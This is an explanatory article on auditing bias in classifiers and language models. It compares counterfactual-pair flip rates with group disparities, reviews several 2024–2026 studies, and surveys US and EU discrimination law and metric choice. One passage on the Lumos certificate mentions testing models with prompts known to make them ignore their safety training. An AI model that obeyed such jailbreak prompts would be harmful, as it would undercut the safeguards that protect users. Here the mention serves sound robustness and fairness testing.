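One run per label for each application is still enough to estimate the average disparity if there are many applications. Proving that a single application fails now takes many more runs. An auditor needs about 200 runs under each label to have an 80% chance of telling an approval probability of 0.9 from one of 0.8. Testing 1,000 applications this way at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about 50 false alarms, so the auditor would need to repeat the runs for every flagged application.

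Some models report the probability of each possible next word, so the auditor can read the probability of "yes" directly. The auditor can instead set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. This removes nearly all the variation between runs, but it reduces the probability to a label and so hides any change too small to alter which word is most likely. With either option, the auditor can't tell whether a harmless rewording would have had the same effect as changing the group.

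### Comparing a group swap with a neutral edit

Yang and colleagues argue that changing the group in a prompt always changes its wording too, so a counterfactual pair measures both effects together. They propose measuring the effect of a neutral edit of the same size and testing whether the group swap has a larger effect.

For each prompt, the researchers' program calculates the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the group swap changes. It then uses another language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same share, with up to 50 attempts. In one patient's message of 58 tokens, swapping the gender changed one token, and the matching paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

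The size of the edit matters because larger paraphrases flip more answers. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on whether patients could look after themselves at home rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens increased from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the model look less sensitive to gender than it is.

The next step is to compare the two changes in the model's output. If *x*<sub>swap</sub> is the prompt with the group changed and *x*<sub>para</sub> is the paraphrase, the main test asks whether

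E[ *D*(*x*, *x*<sub>swap</sub>) − *D*(*x*, *x*<sub>para</sub>) ] > 0,

where *D* is a distance between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts. One choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. It is about 0.02 for a change from 0.95 to 0.85 and only 0.0003 for a change from 0.51 to 0.49, although only the second change flips the label. In simulations, distances like this detected real effects far more often than flip rates did.

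Yang and colleagues also checked that the method could detect an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not matter, had almost no effect on the answer.

### Which findings of bias remain?

In the earlier result on medical exam questions, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 flipped about as many answers after a gender swap as after a paraphrase. A larger model of the same kind flipped 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. The 1.4-point difference was statistically significant, but an auditor without the paraphrase baseline would have reported the full 7.4%, an effect about five times as large.

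The researchers then repeated a test from an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style influenced language models' medical advice more than they influenced human experts' advice. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B three questions about each of 100 patient descriptions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They changed the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, or making the language more colourful. The four changes, three questions, two models and five metrics gave 120 tests. Only five tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model, and none of the 60 gender tests did.

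Yang and colleagues needed paraphrases as a baseline because rerunning the original prompt would not have been enough. They drew ten answers to each version of each prompt and compared the variation between versions with the variation between runs. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than chance. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not distinguishable from that of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain all of the drop from 14 to two, but an edit can clearly have a real effect on a model that is not about gender.

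Another bias did survive. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B and 32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% probability into 38%. But the models were so confident about most biographies that few answers changed. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. An auditor who counted only changed answers could have dismissed a small bias that was consistently in one direction.

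Their most debatable result concerns DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people described by age, race and gender. When the person was described as Black, the log-odds of a favourable answer from Llama 3.1 70B were on average 1.00 higher than for a white man of 60, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect on either Llama model than a paraphrase did.

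These tests measured the size of each change but ignored its direction. Suppose a group swap always raises the log-odds by 1, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 half the time and lowers them by 1 the other half. The changes are equally large, but only the swap creates an average disparity. So the result doesn't rule out a consistent shift in favour of Black people. To test for one, an auditor would compare the average signed change from group swaps with that from paraphrases.

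A group effect can also fail to beat the baseline because the sample is small, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. With 100 patients, or 70 decisions, a real effect of a few points is easy to miss. The paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a group effect harder to detect.

### Failing pairs or differing groups of answers

Many models answer with a paragraph rather than "yes" or "no", so the auditor needs a way to decide whether two answers differ. Two frameworks from 2025 do this in very different ways.

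*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) treats each counterfactual pair as a software test that passes or fails. Under its framework, CAFFE, a model is fair if its output is the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute. CAFFE sends both prompts to the model, measures how similar the two answers are on a scale where 1 means identical, and fails the pair if the similarity is below a threshold. It then reports the share of pairs that failed. As with Garg and colleagues' test of toxicity classifiers, the definition is worst-case but the reported number is an average.

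The researchers took 1,508 stereotypes from a public dataset. For each stereotype and each type of request, such as a question or a recommendation, they had GPT-4o mini write 12 pairs of prompts. In a sample of 10,858 pairs, with the threshold at 0.9, GPT-4o mini failed 75.1%, Mistral 7B 88.5% and Llama 2 7B 92.6%.

These rates depend heavily on how the program measures similarity. They come from latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together. With a measure based on the language model BERT, fewer than 10% of pairs failed for each model. Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most failures. However, they had no independent judgement of which answers were unfair, and their criterion would favour a measure that marked every pair as a failure.

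The comparison with METAL, an earlier framework, has the same problem. For Llama 2 on toxicity detection, the failure rate was 94% with CAFFE and about 32% in METAL's published results. The two used different prompts and counted failures differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that CAFFE is more accurate. CAFFE also compares the text of the answers, so a pair can fail even if both answers give the same toxicity verdict.

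Each model answered each prompt once, so CAFFE has no baseline for how much two answers to the *same* prompt would differ. On ordinary questions, the average similarity between GPT-4o mini's paired answers was 0.80, so a typical pair failed. Some answers should also differ. One of the study's examples pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men with the same question about straight men, and a good answer to the first might discuss homophobia. Parziale and colleagues recognise that a difference isn't always unfair, and leave the final judgement to a human tester.

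Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, compare groups of answers instead. Their definition, group counterfactual fairness, requires

E[ *T*(*R*<sub>A</sub>, *R*<sub>B</sub>) ] ≤ *ε*,

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are sets of answers for the two groups and *T* measures the difference between the sets. An auditor might ask for career advice ten times with different men's names and ten times with different women's names. The program, called FiSCo, splits each answer into separate claims. The similarity of two answers is the share of their claims that the other answer supports.

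With ten answers per group, there are 100 comparisons between the groups and 90 within them. FiSCo calculates

*t* = (mean similarity between groups − mean similarity within groups) / √(*σ*<sub>1</sub>²/100 + *σ*<sub>2</sub>²/90),

where *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the two sets of similarities. It flags the prompt as biased if the difference is statistically significant. The comparisons within each group provide the baseline that CAFFE lacks, since they include both random variation between runs and the effect of changing one man's name to another's.

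Suppose a model words its advice differently every time, and any two answers have a similarity of about 0.8 whether or not the names belong to the same group. If both programs measured similarity this way, CAFFE would fail nearly every pair, while FiSCo would find no difference between the groups.

Xu and colleagues tested nine models and flagged between 5% of prompts (Claude 3 Sonnet, for gender) and 37% (Mistral 7B, for race). At the 5% significance level, the program should flag about 5% of prompts even for an unbiased model, so the Claude result is what chance alone would produce.

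The actual rate of false alarms may be higher because the formula treats the 190 similarities as independent. They come from only 20 answers, so one unusual answer can affect all 19 comparisons it appears in. A safer test would shuffle the group labels among the 20 answers many times and check how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

The method's accuracy is also modest. In test cases constructed so that it was known whether two sets of answers came from the same kind of person, FiSCo was right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the next-best method and 51% for a measure of toxicity. The people in these cases could be as different as a recent graduate and someone with ten years' experience, so subtler differences may be harder to find. FiSCo also doesn't show which group got the better advice, and a harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 runs would rarely be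 among the ten it compares.

### Searching for biased answers, and bounding their probability

Other researchers look for the worst cases on purpose. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites realistic questions to draw the most biased answers from a model. The researchers turned the highest-scoring questions that people had verified into CAB, a benchmark for comparing models. Like an attack on a classifier, the search can show what kinds of biased answers a model gives, but not how often users will see them.

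A certificate, by contrast, puts bounds on how often biased answers occur. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the certification study by Chaudhary and colleagues, argues that checking every prompt is futile because a few will always produce a biased answer. It therefore gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of an unbiased response.

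*Lumos* describes a program that draws opening passages and adds them to the prompts. These passages include random text and variations on prompts known to make models ignore their safety training. A separate classifier then judges whether the model's answers are equivalent, giving one yes-or-no result per draw. If 45 out of 50 draws pass, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true probability of passing runs from about 78% to 97%. This also works for commercial models because the auditor needs only their answers.

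The certificate holds only for that distribution of opening passages, so a result for hostile prompts doesn't show how the model treats ordinary users. The certificate also depends on the judge. If the judge checked only whether two loan decisions matched, the unbiased model that approves everyone with probability 0.9 would pass just 82% of the time. The limits would correctly describe how often the answers match, but the auditor would need a neutral baseline to tell whether the group caused the mismatches.

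### The same hiring gap with three times as many flips

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report both average gaps and individual flips for 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote 24,024 pairs of invented applications for real US job adverts. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, at temperature zero.

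The table shows six of the models. A callback is a "yes", and the disparity is in percentage points.

| Model | Callback rate | Flips favouring White name | Flips favouring Black name | Flip rate | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 for White names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 for Black names |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | 3.7% | 0.16 for Black names |
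| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16 for Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.14 for Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 for Black names |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120b have the same average disparity, a net difference of 39 callbacks, and it is not statistically significant for either model. But changing the candidate's name flipped three times as many decisions for GPT-oss as for Llama 3.3. GPT-oss called back only 13% of candidates, and changing the name turned roughly 44% of its callbacks to White-named candidates into refusals, compared with about 3% for Llama 3.3.

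Gemma 4 had the fewest flips of all 14 models, yet its disparity was statistically significant because nearly two-thirds of the flips favoured the Black-named candidate. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether the pairs that flipped split evenly and ignores the rest. A small imbalance is easier to detect when there are few flips, so a more stable model can appear more biased simply because its results are less noisy.

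Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, significantly favoured White names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant difference. Results for gender followed a similar pattern, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points in favour of women.

The flips are harder to interpret than the average gaps. Gao and colleagues didn't swap one White name for another, so we can't tell how many of GPT-oss's 2,803 flips were due to race and how many would have followed any change of name. Each group's names came from a list, so the effects of particular names partly cancel in the average.

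A single flip is easier to use when a conventional classifier always gives the same score to the same input. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, one rejected applicant scored 28.1 out of 100, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced if the classifier had ignored information related to sex, age and race. A reviewer can act on that case without knowing the average disparity, if the method of removing the information is sound. With a language model, the reviewer would first need to check that the difference persisted over repeated runs and was larger than the effect of a neutral edit.

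### Training a model to ignore the group when it should

Developers can also try to train models to give equivalent answers to both prompts in a pair, but sometimes the group should affect the answer. In October 2026, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* described a dataset of 2,582 prompt pairs that marks this distinction. The prompts in each pair differ in either race (Black or white) or gender (female or male), and each pair has one of three labels.

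| Label | Pairs | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the information about the group | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

The labels allow for asymmetric counterfactuals instead of leaving them out. A language model assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers developed with experts, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels still rest on contestable judgements.

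The study first looked for the source of the bias. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When identical answers were scored under both versions of a prompt, the score was higher under the version with a white person 69.0% of the time, and under the version with a man 73.8% of the time. A constant preference has little effect on the usual training method, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers slightly higher under the prompt that had produced them, so training could teach the language model to tailor its answers to race and gender.

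The most successful remedy compares the two sets of answers under the same prompt. Let *x* and *x*′ be the female and male versions of a prompt, *y* and *y*′ the model's answers to them, and *r* the reward. A simple program, *τ*, swaps the gendered words in an answer, such as "she" and "he". Training then adds a penalty of

½( E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, *τ*(*y*′))] )² + ½( E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, *τ*(*y*))] )².

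The first term is zero if answers written for a man, after the word swap, would score as well on average for a woman as answers written for her. The second term is the same comparison with the genders reversed. This is an expected-case criterion, so two sets of answers can have equal average rewards and still contain different advice.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, first on conversations that didn't mention people and then with reinforcement learning on the invariant pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the gap between groups on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions. Three other language models also judged whether the written answers were equal in substance, tone and assumed ability, and free of irrelevant comments about the group. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored worst on this test, and the new penalty scored best overall. None of the methods kept the DiscrimEval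 gap as small as it had been before reinforcement learning.

One method, which trained the model to give each next word a similar probability under both prompts, did well on yes-or-no questions but poorly on written answers. The model gave general financial advice when "a white person" asked how to save money, but when "a black person" asked, it recommended Black-led institutions and added dubious statistics about Black savers. An audit that checked only yes-or-no decisions could have missed this difference.

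The researchers also trained on a mixture of prompts, applying the penalty only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for dependent pairs stayed close to their starting values, whereas they fell with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the model trained with the new penalty answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently, and its final gap on yes-or-no decisions was as large as with ordinary training.

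## Does the law ask about individual cases or group rates?

Discrimination law covers both individual cases and group rates, under separate claims. In the United States, a *disparate treatment* claim concerns someone treated worse because of a protected attribute. A *disparate impact* claim concerns a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. An employer can lose one claim and win the other.

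### Two claims under one statute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on job discrimination, protects "any individual" from discrimination "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court interpreted it to allow disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts how a power company required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. Congress added disparate-impact claims to the statute in 1991.

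In a disparate-impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have narrowed the gap. An average disparity is therefore not a violation in itself.

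A flip on a counterfactual pair is evidence that the model responds to the attribute, but it doesn't automatically prove disparate treatment. A court asks why an employer turned down a real person, whereas the auditor's applicant is often invented. Group statistics can also be evidence of disparate treatment, according to the National Law Review, so the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact doesn't exactly match the one between single cases and averages.

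European Union law makes a similar distinction. Its directive on racial equality defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another "is, has been or would be" treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" let a court compare the person with a hypothetical one, as in a counterfactual pair. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive sets no numerical threshold for the disadvantage.

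### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other US federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Difference | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
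|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | Pass |
| 50% | 39% | 11 points | 0.78 | Fail |
| 10% | 7% | 3 points | 0.70 | Fail |
| 95% | 77% | 18 points | 0.81 | Pass |

The rule uses a ratio, so it is strict when an employer selects few people and lenient when it selects most of them. In the last row, members of group B are more than four times as likely to be rejected (23% against 5%), and the employer still passes. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) notes that courts and commentators regard the rule as a rule of thumb. The guidelines allow a smaller difference to count if it is statistically significant, and a larger one in a small sample may only reflect sampling error.

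A system can have a perfect ratio of 1.0 between men's and women's selection rates and still decide many applications by sex. Suppose half the men and half the women who apply for a job have a degree. Among applicants with degrees, a model interviews 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Among the rest, it interviews 30% of the men and 50% of the women. Overall, it interviews 40% of each sex. If men and women within each group have the same distribution of scores and the model uses a different cut-off for each sex, changing an applicant's sex flips the decision for the 20% of applicants who score between the two cut-offs. A woman with a degree who scored in that range could have a strong disparate-treatment claim, and the equal overall rates would not rebut it.

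The language models in Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring study would also pass. GPT-oss-120b had a ratio of roughly 0.99 despite its many flips, and even GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured White names, had one of about 0.98.

### A true average and a balanced total

Two Supreme Court cases show how far Title VII protects individuals when an employer defends a policy by citing group averages. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more. The department argued that equal contributions would force men, as a group, to subsidise women.

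The Court accepted the statistics and ruled against the department. Many women die younger than the average man, so they had paid more without getting more in return. The Court held that even a true generalisation about a group doesn't justify applying it to a member it doesn't fit. It asked whether the treatment of a person "but for that person's sex would be different", which is the same question an auditor asks with a counterfactual pair. The answer was yes for every employee. If a model penalises women, an employer therefore can't defend it by showing that sex improves its predictions.

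*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a written test that state employees had to pass to become supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed, compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates. The state then chose whom to promote from those who had passed, and it promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates.

| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of Black to white rate |
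|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted after passing | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted overall | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at the two steps, 0.68 × 2.49, so a second step can hide any disparity in the first. Connecticut argued that its "bottom line" was fair. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was no defence, because the promotions did nothing for the Black candidates whom the test had excluded. Those candidates could challenge the test, and the state would have to show that the test was job-related.

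The four dissenting justices objected that the majority had mixed up the two claims. They argued that since a worker proves disparate impact with group figures, the employer should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process. The objection has some force, since the excluded candidates relied on a group pass rate to bring an individual complaint. But the majority's rule has a practical advantage when auditing a classifier that is one step in a longer process, because measuring only the final hires would miss a screening model that rejects one group too often if a recruiter later compensates for it.

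### What New York City makes auditors calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires audits of this kind for automated hiring tools. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and it must publish a summary of the results. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate for a category / selection rate for the most selected category.

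The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations would expose fairness gerrymandering, such as in Kearns and colleagues' example, where the classifier has an impact ratio of 1 for each sex and each race but 0 for Black women.

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure can miss disparities among the top candidates. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves centred on 60, with a standard deviation of 12 for men and 8 for women. Half of each sex scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, 4.8% of the men and 0.6% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.13.

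Both versions are ratios of group rates. The law doesn't require the auditor to test whether changing an applicant's sex or race, or harmlessly rewording a CV, affects the result. It doesn't set a minimum ratio either, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite that ratio in a claim under another law.

### Bias and robustness in the EU AI Act

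The EU's AI Act covers bias and robustness in separate articles and does not set a metric for either. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article doesn't specify how to measure bias or how large a bias is acceptable, so a developer could meet the bias requirement with group rates, counterfactual pairs or both.

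Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. The article mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. This requirement resembles the worst-case tests security researchers use, but the article doesn't define a neighbourhood, specify an attack or set a minimum robust accuracy. Developers must declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, and the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

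Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. As the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU discrimination law already applies to employers that use AI hiring tools.

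### US federal policy since April 2025

New York requires employers to publish group ratios, but the federal government has been trying to stop enforcing disparate-impact law, which gives those ratios much of their legal significance. The White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order of April 23, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed every agency to give such cases low priority and to review those already under way.

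The agencies have since acted on it. Under a memorandum of September 15, 2025, the EEOC closed its investigations of complaints based only on disparate impact and issued letters allowing the workers to sue on their own, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). One of those workers, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC for closing her case, in which she had complained that strict delivery quotas in effect denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this affected women more. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money.

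The Office of Legal Counsel followed with an opinion on June 9, 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. Under the opinion, disparate impact would be used only to detect practices that are probably intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

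The opinion's main argument is that pressure to equalise group rates leads employers to treat individuals differently by race. This can happen. Suppose a test with a cut-off of 70 passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. The employer lowers the cut-off for group B until 40% pass, which raises the ratio to 0.80. Anyone who scores between the two cut-offs now passes or fails depending on their group, so the employer has removed evidence of disparate impact by committing disparate treatment. The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful.

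But employers can reduce a gap in other ways, such as by dropping a question that doesn't predict performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the law tests whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that this remains one of the few existing checks on AI hiring tools. The opinion's reading is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and that later decisions require a narrower reading.

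Such an opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts, and it can't repeal the 1991 statute. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable under Title VII and under state and local laws. The main change so far is in who brings the cases, since a rejected applicant can sue but can't count on the EEOC to investigate.

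Federal agencies have begun to drop the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Labor Department's rules for federal contractors included a copy of the guidelines, as the law firm Littler explains, and OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed those rules effective October 26, 2026. The federal personnel office, OPM, has deleted references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported, but there was no public sign of one by early December. The White House's regulatory office has nonetheless extended approval for record-keeping under the guidelines until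 June 2029, as DirectEmployers (2026) notes.

### Choosing the fairest-looking result

Even where a law uses group rates, a company may be able to choose a flattering one. Black and colleagues call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination-hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. A developer can do the same with fairness, deliberately or not, by training many models, testing them on different samples and keeping whichever looks fairest.

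Researchers trained four types of model on mortgage applications from Boston, using a standard tool to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.08 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. On one of the ten divisions, however, its gap was only 6.74 points, the smallest of the four. A company could therefore make logistic regression look like the fairest model by reporting only that division.

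Some of that variation is expected. If a model's true gap is 9 points and each estimate has a standard error of 4, the smallest of ten independent estimates will average about 3 points. Reporting all ten, or their average, would remove the advantage of choosing the smallest.

In a second experiment, Black and colleagues trained the models on applications from the county that contains Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points. The random forest had looked fairest in the original county, but its gap rose from 1.02 to 5.94 points, and a different model did better in the new area. Averaging over more samples from the original county would not have revealed these changes.

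Black and colleagues argue that US rules did little to prevent either problem. They examined federal initiatives from 2022 to 2024, including an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some called for continued monitoring after a system goes into use, but none set out how to show that a fairness result would hold up on new data. NIST's framework for managing AI risks, for example, includes a check on whether a system keeps performing well in varied circumstances, but doesn't apply it to fairness. Courts, by contrast, have long required workers who allege disparate impact to show that the gap isn't due to chance. Black and colleagues think companies that claim their models are fair should meet a comparable standard.

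The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness to stay consistent throughout a system's life, but doesn't require the same of differences between groups. It does address bias in systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs could become new training data. Local Law 144's yearly audits would catch some changes in these differences, but only after employers had used the tool on real applicants.

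Black and colleagues recommend that companies report confidence intervals for their fairness results, register their tests in advance and record every analysis they try. They also suggest that regulators test models on a population the developer hasn't seen, much as they test banks against undisclosed financial shocks. Developers can still learn to fit a hidden test if they take it often enough, so the regulator would need to change it regularly.

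## Which metric should an audit use?

The EU AI Act largely leaves the choice of metric to developers and auditors, and New York's hiring law prescribes only one of the calculations they might need. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide the purpose of a test first, because it shapes every later decision. A system may need several metrics if people have different questions about it.

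### One audit of a comment filter

Suppose a website uses a filter to remove abusive comments. An auditor collects 100,000 comments that mention group A, replaces the identity word in each with one for group B, and runs the filter on both versions. The swap causes the filter to remove 2,100 comments that it had left up and leave up 1,900 that it had removed.

The average disparity is (2,100 − 1,900)/100,000, or 0.2 percentage points against group B. The flip rate is (2,100 + 1,900)/100,000, or 4%. In a separate test, the auditor adds random typos to abusive comments that the filter catches, and one in 10,000 gets through.

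| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter remove more comments when they mention group B? | Average disparity | Yes, by 0.2 points |
| How often does the identity word change the decision? | Flip rate | 4% of comments |
| How many of these comments did the filter remove that it would have left up under the other word? | Flips in one direction | 1,900 |
| How often does an accidental typo let abuse through? | Failure rate under random typos | 0.01% |
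| Can a spammer get abuse through? | Existence test | Yes |
| How long would a spammer need? | Tries for a 95% chance of success | About 30,000 |

The disparity is small but probably real. If the 4,000 flips were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two directions would have a standard deviation of about 63, so a difference of 200 is unlikely to be chance. On a site with 5 million comments about group B each month, a disparity of 0.2 points would mean about 10,000 extra removals.

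The 1,900 comments matter because real people wrote them about group A, and the filter removed them but would have left them up if they had mentioned group B instead. Those writers may have a complaint even though the average disparity is against group B. To find writers of comments about group B who have the same complaint, the auditor would have to start from comments that originally mentioned group B.

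The 4% flip rate also needs a neutral baseline. If changing an unrelated word flipped 3.8% of the decisions, the website's main problem would be an unstable filter.

For typos, it matters most who makes them. If ordinary users post a million abusive comments with typos in a year, about 100 will get through. A spammer can keep trying typos until one gets a comment through, then post that comment 50,000 times, and every copy will get through until the website changes the filter. The 0.01% rate still helps the website plan its defences. If it blocks an account after 20 rejected comments, a spammer guessing at random would need about 1,500 accounts to make 30,000 tries. A spammer with a better search method would need fewer.

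### Opponents, disasters and unfamiliar users

An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone gains from making the classifier fail. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical image classifiers that needed different tests. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it with six kinds of attack because deliberate manipulation is a plausible risk in digital pathology. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in X-rays, and a different team trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Its most likely problem was a change in patients, which an attack on individual pixels wouldn't reveal.

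Attackers can also distort an average. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies auditors who share their estimates of a language model's average disparity when some of the auditors are attackers. An attack succeeds if the combined estimate makes an unfair model look fair. A company could achieve a similar effect by choosing which comments the auditor sees.

The choice of metric also depends on how serious a single failure can be. Wrongly removing 10,000 comments is usually about twice as bad as wrongly removing 5,000, so the failure rate multiplied by the number of comments is a reasonable measure of the harm. But missing one credible murder threat may do more harm than thousands of ordinary failures, so it is worth searching for such failures even if they are rare.

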